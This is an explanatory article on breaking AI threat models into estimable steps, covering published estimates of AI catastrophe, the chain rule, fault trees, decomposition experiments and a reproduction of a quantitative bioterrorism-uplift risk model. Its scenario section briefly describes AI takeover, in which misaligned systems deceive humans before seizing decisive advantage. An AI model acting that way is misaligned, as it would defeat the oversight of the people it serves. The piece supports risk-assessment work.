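# Breaking AI threat models into steps that experts can judge reliably

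## What it means to divide an AI threat model into steps

A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to a particular harm. It specifies who acts, what abilities they need and which events have to happen along the way. AI developers, regulators and researchers use threat models to decide which dangers to test for and which safeguards to build. Some risk analysts use the term only when an adversary intends the harm, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) does. Others use it more broadly, which has the advantage of also covering accidents, AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, and slow changes that nobody planned.

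A threat model is most useful for decisions when it includes a probability, but estimates for the worst outcomes differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, reports that its expert survey panel put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In a September 2026 post quoted by Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Estimates from other public figures range even more widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton added that anybody giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

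### How far the estimates really disagree

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. People use "doom" to mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or the loss of human control over society. Sources can also describe the same person's estimate differently. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, whereas Scribner gives it as a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

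Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on how much harm counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That is far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 0.3% by the same year, but the survey used a lower threshold. It counted as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The panel's figure was for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population, today over 800 million people, within five years. The panel gave a catastrophe of that size a 2% chance by 2050, while its median expert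 gave a 62% chance by then to an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

By contrast, the different definitions make the disagreement between the panel and Hubinger larger. If AI kills everyone, it has also killed more than 10% of people, so the chance of extinction cannot exceed the chance of AI killing more than 10% (leaving aside a very slow extinction). Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, and the panel's figure for that year should lie between 0.3% and 2%. Its figure for extinction should be lower still. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century and a 3% chance of extinction. The tournament's superforecasters, generalists with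 a documented record of accurate forecasts, gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Both groups considered extinction four to six times less likely than catastrophe. Hubinger and the median panellist therefore differ by a factor of at least five, and probably by much more. They also disagree about systems that do not exist yet, since Hubinger considers the risk from present models low, as Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

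A direct estimate is a judgement of the final outcome made without first estimating the steps that lead to it. An outsider has very little evidence for telling whether such an estimate is well founded, and past successes can't settle the question. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made it possible to score forecasters by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting doesn't help when the forecast is about the death of all humans, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, because there have been none.

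### Three kinds of scenario

The scenarios behind these numbers fall into three broad groups. In a takeover, AI systems with goals that conflict with what people want act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over humans, perhaps after deceiving them for a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) says that takeover and deliberate misuse have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI.

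In misuse, people such as terrorists or criminals use an AI system to cause harm intentionally. The relevant measure is uplift, the increase in a person's ability or in risk that comes from access to the system. It must be compared with a baseline, the level of ability or risk without AI. If a group would succeed in one of a hundred attempts without AI and in three with a model's help, the uplift is two percentage points, because the baseline one percent isn't due to AI.

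In gradual disempowerment, the scenario Kulveit and colleagues develop, companies, governments and other institutions replace human labour and judgement bit by bit with more competitive AI, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This involves no attack and no sudden jump in AI ability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, so a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, for instance, would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

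### The proposal and its two claims

When estimates of a scenario's probability vary widely, analysts can divide the scenario into steps instead of asking anyone to judge the whole. Each step is a single event or condition narrow enough for someone to measure or judge on its own. Dividing the scenario is called decomposition, and computing an estimate for the whole from the estimates for the steps is called recombination. A network security specialist may have no useful opinion about the end of civilisation but still know roughly how often intruders get past a certain kind of defence, and there may be records to check the answer against.

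*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often something starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the whole sequence is to follow, and how much harm results. In an invented example, if there are five attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $50 million a year. Tests of what an AI model can do supply only some of these inputs. As Touzet and colleagues stress, a capability score measures a source of risk, but not who would use the capability, against which targets, or how harm would follow. The steps therefore have to cover human behaviour and defences as well as the model.

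The proposal makes two claims, and it is easy to accept both on evidence for only one. The first is that experts can judge the steps reliably, or at least more reliably than they can judge the final outcome. A record of good answers to similar questions would support this. The second is that the experts' answers can be combined without losing the reliability gained by dividing the model into steps. A good record at each step does not establish this, because the list of steps may omit a route to the harm, or the experts may correctly answer questions other than the ones the calculation requires. Even if the method of combining the answers is sound, the final estimate will be poor if the answers are poor guesses.

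Even where both claims are in doubt, dividing the question can show where people disagree. Suppose one person reaches 10% by multiplying 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, while another reaches 0.3% by multiplying 0.8, 0.5 and 0.0075. They agree on the first two steps, which they could not have seen from the totals alone, so they can spend their time on the third. Murray and colleagues count finding where people disagree among the main reasons for putting numbers on a model. However, they do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption, and gradual disempowerment is more like those risks than like a cyberattack.

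### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Recombining the steps depends on conditional probability, the probability of one event given that certain others have happened. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 5% assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, and at 1% assuming slow progress.

Formally, the probability of B given A is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A:

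P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Doing the same again for a third event, with "A and B" now as the condition, gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule is exact for any number of events, provided that each new factor is the probability of an event given all the earlier ones. It does not assume that the events are independent. The events can be taken in any order, although experts usually find it easiest to think through them in the order they would occur.

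Murray and colleagues quote a three-step formula of this type from another framework for assessing AI risk. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and then by the probability that harm occurs if someone misuses it. The last probability is conditional only on misuse, because misuse already implies that the capability exists. With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01, or 1%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the capability would exist in 500, someone would misuse it in 100 of those 500, and harm would follow in 10 of those 100.

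The same picture shows how the second claim can fail while the first holds. Suppose three experts know these futures perfectly, but the analyst forgets to state the conditions and asks only how likely each event is. The first expert answers 0.5. The second answers 0.1, because misuse occurs in 100 of the 1,000 futures, and the third answers 0.01, because harm occurs in 10. Every answer is right, but their product is 0.0005, a twentieth of the true probability of harm.

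### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

Real threat models have more than three steps and usually more than one path, so analysts draw them as diagrams. An event tree starts from a first event and branches wherever things could go differently, most often where a safeguard could work or fail. Drawn as an event tree, the example above has four endings: no capability (500 futures), a capability that nobody misuses (400), misuse without harm (90), and harm (10). The chain rule gives the probability of each ending, and these probabilities add up to 1.

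A fault tree runs backward from a harm to its possible causes. It joins causes with an AND gate where all of them are necessary and with an OR gate where any one is enough. In the example, the harm would sit above an AND gate connecting the three conditions, and a second route to the harm, such as an accident, would enter through an OR gate. If the two routes cannot both occur, their probabilities add. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the two kinds of tree are often used together, and both were first applied on a large scale in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

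A Bayesian network is a graph in which each point is an event or condition, with arrows leading to whatever it directly influences. Every point has a table giving its probability for each combination of the conditions that feed into it. A network can therefore show that a single condition, such as the quality of a country's defences, affects several steps at once, which a simple chain of steps tends to hide. However, a network can require many judgements. Experts must supply eight conditional probabilities for a yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no influences, and 1,024 for one with ten. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes them awkward for modelling gradual disempowerment, in which economic power buys political influence and political influence brings more economic power. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which of these structures suits which kind of AI risk.

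### The stages of the procedure

The analyst first states the harm and the deadline precisely and decides whether dividing the question is likely to help. Murray and colleagues' six stages come next: choosing the scenarios, dividing each one into steps, estimating the baseline, selecting risk indicators (measurable things, such as test scores, used to infer the value of a step), using them to estimate the uplift, and combining the results. They combine the results with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input from its uncertainty range, to produce a range of totals. The analyst also needs to check how reliable each person has been on similar questions before using their numbers, and afterwards to compare the total with evidence that wasn't used to produce it.

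## When dividing a question makes the answer more accurate

Dividing a threat model into steps takes effort and gives experts more questions to get wrong, so the analyst should first decide whether it is likely to improve the answer. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether dividing a question makes answers more accurate, mostly by asking people to estimate numbers they don't know. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they had no idea, but they would reject 100 million as too high and 1,000 as too low. This shows that they know something relevant, and smaller questions may help them use it.

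### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School. About half answered questions directly, and the rest answered smaller questions from which the researchers calculated the total. One question was how many postcards Philadelphia high school students had sent in for a radio station's contest. Students in the second group instead estimated the area's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those students who entered the contest, and the average number of cards per entrant.

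The researchers measured error as a factor, so an answer that is double or half the true value has an error of 2. Dividing the question gave a significantly better result in nine of 13 comparisons and a worse one in only one. It helped most where the students knew least. They already had a fair idea of the number of American families, and their typical error was between 1.2 and 1.4 with either method. On the postcard question, the typical direct answer was wrong by a factor of 831 in one group and 351 in another. The typical divided answers were still wrong by factors of 148 and 185, so even a large improvement can leave an answer useless.

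MacGregor and Armstrong argued that dividing works best when the whole is hard to estimate, people's errors on the parts are proportionally smaller than their error on the whole, and the errors on the parts don't lean strongly in the same direction. Two parts that are each 20% too high, multiplied together, make the total 44% too high. They expected dividing to help mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, which people find hard to judge. For example, a misprint in the 1975 article gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the figure without question.

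MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed earlier studies. Dividing the question reduced the typical error from a factor of 99.3 to 3.0 for six quantities that had more than seven digits and drew widely varying answers, such as the number of imported cars. It raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller quantities that drew similar answers, such as the number of physicians. They chose the cut-offs between these groups when they already had the data, so their new experiment is the better test. They recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper, randomly assigned them to direct or divided questions, and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities.

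| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Typical error factor, direct | Typical error factor, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Bushels of wheat per year, world | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
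| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Presidents to date | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |

Dividing the question improved five of the six estimates of large quantities, although only three of the improvements were statistically significant. It worsened three of the four estimates of small quantities, significantly so for the estimate about immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. The ratio between the two factors, a more natural measure of improvement, has a median of about four.

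Dividing the question about immigrants did not make answers more accurate because its parts were no easier than the whole. People's answers to each part varied as much as their direct answers did, and their errors were not independent. One part was the population of the United States, which an analyst could have looked up but the typical participant got wrong by a factor of almost two. The wheat question, by contrast, met all three conditions, and dividing it cut the error from 45.71 to 6.92.

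Dividing a question mostly removed enormous errors and did not make people's estimates precise. Only 9.0% of estimates from divided questions came within 10% of the true value, compared with 10.9% of direct estimates. Participants had expected 32.6% and 38.9% to come that close, respectively, so both groups were badly overconfident.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial with about 20 people before choosing a method. The analyst compares how much people's answers vary on the whole question, on each part and on the recombined total, and keeps the direct question if its answers vary less. Someone building a threat model could do the same with a small group of experts. However, the trial measures only agreement, so it won't reveal a mistake that all the experts make.

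### From quantities to probabilities

These experiments used ordinary people and quantities that anyone could check in an almanac. A threat model needs conditional probabilities, some of them for events that have never happened. Its extreme numbers are also very small, while those in the experiments were very large. MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities, such as an American's one in 100 million chance of dying of botulism next year, but they did not test any. Their results make it plausible, but do not show, that dividing a question would help with such probabilities.

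One reason to expect dividing a question to help is that people tend to exaggerate the chance that several things will all happen. Beyth-Marom set out to explain this tendency in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981). Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only an 11% chance of all happening, and someone judging the whole story at once may guess higher. But multiplying may bias the answer downward. In *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer niplav cites two authors who argue that multiplied estimates reliably come out too low. If a multiplied estimate is lower than a direct one, the gap alone doesn't show which of them is wrong.

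Experiments with probabilities have given mixed results. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, had graduate business students judge 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. The divided judgements were more accurate, and they were also more consistent when the students answered the questions again. The method works like this invented example. If a bank has a 10% chance of failing in a recession and a 1% chance otherwise, and the chance of a recession is 30%, then the bank's overall chance of failing is

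0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

This is a weighted average, so the answer always lies between the two conditional probabilities, and an error in either one counts only in proportion to its weight. In a chain of steps, by contrast, doubling any single step doubles the total. Kleinmuntz and colleagues explain their result by saying that combining the estimates reduces random errors and overly extreme judgements. Their result is good evidence for asking about an AI catastrophe separately under fast and slow AI progress and then averaging, but weaker evidence for multiplying six steps together. Even for averages, finer division isn't always better. The mathematical analysis in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) found that dividing always helps in some cases, never helps in others, and sometimes helps only near an optimal number of parts.

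The older experiment closest to a threat model found no benefit from dividing the question. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, asked 36 people to forecast real events. They combined people's simple and conditional probabilities into forecasts of compound events, and compared these with direct forecasts of the same events. The recombined forecasts were no better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities were no closer to how often the events happened. They were also no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The participants were few and had no training in forecasting, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit for experts.

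Few other studies have tested when dividing a question helps. The LessWrong post quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found "relatively little research over the last 25 years" on this and knew of only a few comparisons with control groups. In one of these, people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. Lawrence and colleagues also pass on a warning that dividing can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people out. Commenters under the post added two more concerns. People who divide a question usually think about it for longer, which could explain any improvement, and being given a list of parts may keep people from making a better one themselves. Armstrong and colleagues had briefly looked into the second concern. Eleven students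 who divided two questions themselves did slightly worse than eleven who were given a ready-made division, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Tests with AI forecasters

Language models can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, which has made larger tests possible. Researchers usually compare the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

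*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 instructions on four models from 2024, using 100 yes-or-no questions. Telling the models to break the event into parts raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, by 0.007, and telling them to make a step-by-step numerical estimate raised it by 0.008. Neither change was statistically significant. In a second study with six models, an instruction written by superforecasters made the forecasts significantly worse, raising the score by 0.023. It told the model to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds again assuming each was true, and then give a final answer. In all of these tests, the model had to combine the parts into a final forecast itself and could not look anything up.

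Systems that gather evidence first have done better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI system research and forecast three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions. A second model's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better) when these forecasts were added to its notes. But the subquestions also brought in extra research, done two days later, so the gain may have come from better information.

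The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to combine evidence. It calculates a starting probability, usually from a statistical model, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each further piece of evidence. In an invented example, a starting probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and evidence that doubles the odds makes them 1 to 2, or 33%. The system also checks that no factor repeats what the starting probability already includes. With GPT-5.4, it scored 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.1342 for an ordinary search-and-reason system. On questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.0870 and 0.1028. Again, the two systems did not search for the same things.

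*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that problem by giving both methods the same evidence. In one, a model read all the evidence and made a forecast. In the other, it judged each item without seeing the rest, and a formula combined the judgements. The second method did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration, and still did better when the researchers controlled for the amount of computation. This is the cleanest evidence that dividing a judgement and combining the parts mechanically can improve a forecast. However, *LEAP* divided the evidence about one event, whereas a threat model divides the event itself into a chain of other events. None of the four studies multiplied a chain of conditional probabilities and compared the product with a direct forecast.

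### The dispute over SaferAI's cyber models

In 2026, this gap in the evidence was the subject of an argument on LessWrong. SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, had posted a summary of its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models calculate yearly damage from experts' judgments of the steps. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, suggested that cybersecurity experts would estimate the damage better if SaferAI asked them about it directly. Jakub Krys replied for SaferAI.

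Roger's main argument was that a fixed list of steps may leave out reactions and other changes that an expert thinking about total damage can allow for. Attackers will attempt more attacks if attacks become very profitable, and defenders will spend more on security if they start losing a lot of money. The easiest targets may also run out, governments may intervene, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. Roger considered such omissions more important than the precision of any single step.

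Reactions by attackers and defenders can greatly change the expected loss. Suppose that 100 attacks a year each have a 5% chance of causing $1 million in damage, for an expected loss of $5 million. If AI doubles the chance of success and nothing else changes, the loss rises to $10 million. If the higher profits also triple the number of attacks, it rises to $30 million. If defenders instead bring the chance of success back down to 5%, the loss stays at $5 million. Krys agreed that SaferAI's models don't capture this well, but doubted that direct estimates would do better. Both points are sound, since the model leaves these reactions out and nobody has shown that experts account for them correctly when they answer directly. An analyst can also add a reaction to the model, for instance by asking how many attacks there would be if the chance of success doubled.

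Krys argued for narrow questions on the grounds that experts find them easier and agree on them more readily, but neither is evidence of accuracy. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who answered divided questions generally felt that they knew less, including on the wheat question, where they were far more accurate. Roger pointed out, rightly, that experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with the model. If an analyst only multiplies their answers using the structure the organisers chose, and never asks for the total, that disagreement stays hidden.

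Krys's stronger argument was that a broad question about yearly damage might lead each expert to picture a different scenario, since SaferAI found that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. Narrow questions make it easier to tell a real disagreement from a misunderstanding. However, some of this benefit comes from defining terms carefully, which is also possible with a direct question. Krys also granted that having experts imagine different scenarios might be good, because averaging their answers would then cover more possibilities.

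Dividing a question can be useful even when it doesn't make the answer more accurate, because it can show which steps contribute most to the risk, which a single figure for yearly damage can't. SaferAI wants this information so that it can say which defences and tests are worth paying for. Roger also saw a use for narrow data, but wanted experts to treat it as an input to a broader judgement instead of calculating the risk from it mechanically.

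Neither side had direct evidence about which method gives the more accurate total. Krys cited research in favour of dividing, including work by Kleinmuntz and colleagues, but noted that it is old and might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. Krys also acknowledged that any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions may be lost when the answers are combined. SaferAI had not compared the two methods because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts, but it hoped to use direct estimates to calibrate the divided ones. Roger said he did not know the field well.

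### An experiment that would settle it

A fair comparison of direct and divided estimates needs questions whose answers will become known, such as how much ransomware will cost a country's hospitals next year. Researchers would randomly divide cybersecurity experts into four groups and give them all the same definitions and the same information about current AI models. The first group would estimate the total directly. The second would do the same but write out its reasons and spend as long as the third group, to control for the effect of extra thinking. The third would judge only the steps, and the researchers would combine its judgments with a formula fixed in advance. The fourth would judge the steps, see the combined total and have the chance to change it, which is close to what Roger recommends.

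At the end of the year, the researchers would score the estimates for the steps as well as the totals, then put the true values of the steps into the formula. If the true values gave the right total and the experts' values did not, the experts misjudged the steps. If the true values gave a wrong total, the model left something out or combined the steps incorrectly. An increase in attacks that the experts failed to foresee would show up as a misjudged step.

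The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that the researchers use yes-or-no questions and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each question gets one forecast by each method, the number of questions they need is roughly

(2.8 × standard deviation of the difference in scores / size of the average difference)².

When Schoenegger and colleagues told models to break events into parts, the standard deviation was 0.128. At that level of variation, detecting an average difference of 0.01, about the size of the gains that Bosse and Cao reported, would take about 1,300 questions. The LessWrong post proposed a trial of 70 forecasts, but even a trial with 70 pairs could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.04. AI forecasters could answer 1,300 questions. Human experts could answer a smaller set of questions about quantities, where errors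 by factors of ten or more make differences easier to see.

In the meantime, an analyst can collect both a direct estimate and one built from the steps, as long as the experts give each before they see the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier study in which people who had made two different estimates of the same quantity tended to settle on a value in between, which would hide the disagreement. If the experts' estimates for the steps multiply to 1% but their direct estimate is 10%, the analyst should ask them what the steps leave out.

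## Dividing a scenario into steps: a bioterrorism example

An analyst must choose the steps before asking for estimates. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes the same order, with scenarios first and evidence about their probabilities second. A badly chosen step can make the overall estimate wrong even if experts estimate that step perfectly.

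### Rules for choosing the steps

The analyst should first specify the harm, how large it must be to count, and the period it covers. For example, a hypothetical company might want to know its risk from invoice fraud. "Will criminals defraud us?" is too vague, because one expert may count a $500 loss and another may be thinking about the next ten years. "Will we lose more than $100,000 to a false invoice this year?" is much harder to misunderstand.

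Each step in a chain must be necessary, meaning that the harm can't happen if the step fails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals target the company this year, and a 10% chance that they then get help from an employee. The company pays the false invoice in 80% of cases with inside help and in 20% without it. An analyst who treats inside help as a required step gets

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%.

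But criminals can succeed without an insider, so the calculation needs two branches:

0.5 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.13, or 13%.

The first calculation misses more than two thirds of the risk, even though every number in it is correct. The mistake is easy to make because the story with the insider is more detailed and sounds more like a real crime. To catch it, the analyst can check whether the harm could still happen if a step failed, and put the step on a branch if it could.

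The opposite mistake is to leave out a necessary step. This treats the step as certain to succeed, which makes the overall estimate too high. It can happen when nobody knows how to measure the step. Touzet and colleagues complain that attempts to quantify AI risk are usually based on the available measurements instead of a detailed causal scenario.

Each question must also state which earlier steps have already happened, as the chain rule requires. No two steps may cover the same obstacle. If the 20% chance of payment without inside help already accounts for payments that the bank blocks, a separate step for the bank counts those blocked payments twice.

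The analyst should stop dividing when the smaller steps have no better evidence than the larger one, because each extra guess adds another chance of error. For novel or very rare events, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. It also recommends that assessors write down the assumptions behind each estimate, so that others can see what would change it.

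### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the non-profit GovAI, divides a bioterrorism scenario into steps to estimate how much the risk to society would rise if an AI model passed certain tests of biological ability. Its risk model gives the probability per year of an epidemic that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The attackers are individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The scenario assumes they make the pathogen themselves, so they must succeed in the laboratory. Other routes and larger groups would need separate risk models, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from such an AI.

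The model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Parameter | What it measures | Main sources | Evidence, as rated by Righetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, actors | People with a given education and enough money | US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | High |
| L, laboratory success | Share of them who could do the laboratory work | An earlier expert estimate, a survey, error rates in other technical work | Low |
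| O, operational success | Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | Records of terrorist plots and other crimes, a survey | Medium |
| R, radicalisation | Share of those who would try in a given year | Case studies of past attempts, rates of other rare violence, a survey | Low |
| E, escalation | Chance that a release leads to an epidemic | Conversations with experts, an earlier risk analysis | Low |
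| D, damages | Number of deaths if it does | The history of natural epidemics | High |

The survey included 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Several values are also based on reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to the one in question to suggest a rate. In each case, Righetti compared the sources and used judgement to choose a value.

L already accounts for how long a person would keep trying, because Righetti estimated it by averaging the chance of success over people who would give up after different lengths of time. Including persistence as a seventh factor would have counted it twice.

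The first four parameters have separate values for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money.

### Reproducing the result

Righetti compares the present risk with the risk if AI crossed two thresholds and nobody added safeguards. An AI crosses the first if, in a randomised trial, it raises the share of STEM graduates who complete a specified laboratory task by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. It crosses the second if it helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average.

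| Group | A | L | O | Could succeed (A × L × O) | R, per million per year | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs, baseline | 150,000 | 20% | 65% | 19,500 | 0.3 | 0.00585 |
| STEM graduates, baseline | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 52,000 | 0.03 | 0.00156 |
| Others, baseline | 200 million | 0.05% | 26% | 26,000 | 0.01 | 0.00026 |
| Biology PhDs, with AI | 150,000 | 40% | 65% | 39,000 | 0.3 | 0.01170 |
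| STEM graduates, with AI | 20 million | 11% | 26% | 572,000 | 0.06 | 0.03432 |
| Others, with AI | 200 million | 1% | 26% | 520,000 | 0.02 | 0.01040 |

The last column adds up to 0.00767 without AI and 0.05642 with it. E is 20% in both cases, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is

0.00767 × 0.2 = 0.0015, or 0.15%, without AI, and
0.05642 × 0.2 = 0.0113, or 1.13%, with AI.

Righetti reports 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02–1.4%, rising to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15–13%.

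Repeating the calculation with the figures in the report's summary tables gives a different result, because these tables round L for the third group up to 0.1%, which doubles that group's contribution. They also label O as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", although the text defines it as the share who succeed. Only the text's definition fits the results. If O were the share stopped, 232,500 people could succeed today, compared with the 89,000 that Righetti reports and the 97,500 in the table above. The report also gives three values of O for people without a PhD: 33% in the executive summary, 26% in the detailed tables and 50% in one passage of the text. The table above uses 26%. Using 50% would raise the baseline only to 0.19%.

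The remaining gaps arise because the reported figures are medians of 100,000 Monte Carlo runs. Most of the ranges are skewed, with a long tail of high values, so the median result need not equal the product of the central values. Also, although R for the PhDs is the median of its range, D, at 2.5 million deaths, is close to the mean of a range whose median is about 1 million. As a result, the central values multiply to about 3,800 deaths a year without AI, while the simulation gives a median of 2,000. With AI, the simulated median is 14,000.

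A median can also understate the risk. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.2% or 3%, the median is 0.2%, but the overall chance of an epidemic next year is the average, 1.1%. The reported ranges roughly fit a lognormal curve, a common skewed distribution. On that assumption, the average yearly chance is about 0.35% without AI and 2.6% with it, more than twice the headline figures.

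An analyst who combined the three groups and used average values would get a baseline risk of 0.02% instead of 0.15%, because the people most able to succeed are also the most likely to try. PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for 76% of the baseline risk. With AI, their share falls to 21% and STEM graduates account for most of the risk.

The table also shows how much of the increase follows from the laboratory trial. Raising L for STEM graduates to 11% alone increases the yearly risk from 0.15% to 0.47%. Righetti assumes that the same AI would double the PhDs' success rate and raise everyone else's from 0.05% to 1%, which brings the risk to 0.68%. The rest of the increase comes from doubling R for the two groups without PhDs, on the grounds that more people might try if they were more likely to succeed. This assumption is plausible, but it accounts for almost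 half of the total increase, and neither of the two tests measures whether more people would try.

O doesn't change, even though the second test is about operational success. Righetti reasons that the people who get through the laboratory work today are unusually capable, which also helps them with the practical obstacles. With AI, less capable people would get that far, and Righetti assumes this roughly cancels out the AI's help with planning. O stays the same only because it is a conditional probability, and an analyst who estimated it for the general population would have missed this offsetting effect.

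### Which parameters can be tested

The six parameters rest on very different kinds of evidence. Statistical agencies count graduates and measure wealth, so A is fairly secure. D relies on an analogy with natural epidemics. There are centuries of data on these, but the average depends heavily on a few enormous epidemics.

Experiments can measure L better than any other parameter, and the research group Active Site has since run a laboratory trial with novices. Estimates made before the trial varied widely. An earlier group of 12 experts gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance of success, the survey's median answers imply about 11% for PhDs, and Righetti chose 20%. Realistic exercises could also test parts of O, but no trial can reproduce everything an attacker would face.

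R and E are much harder to estimate. For STEM graduates, Righetti started from about two cases in the past 30 years in which someone might have attempted such an attack if they had been able to, which gives a rate of 0.01 per million people per year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests 0.1, and Righetti chose a value between the two, 0.03. The survey produced far higher figures, from 1 to 100 per million for PhDs, which Righetti treated as an upper bound because some answers seemed unreasonably high. That may be right, but using even 1 per million for PhDs would raise the baseline risk from 0.15% to 0.43%.

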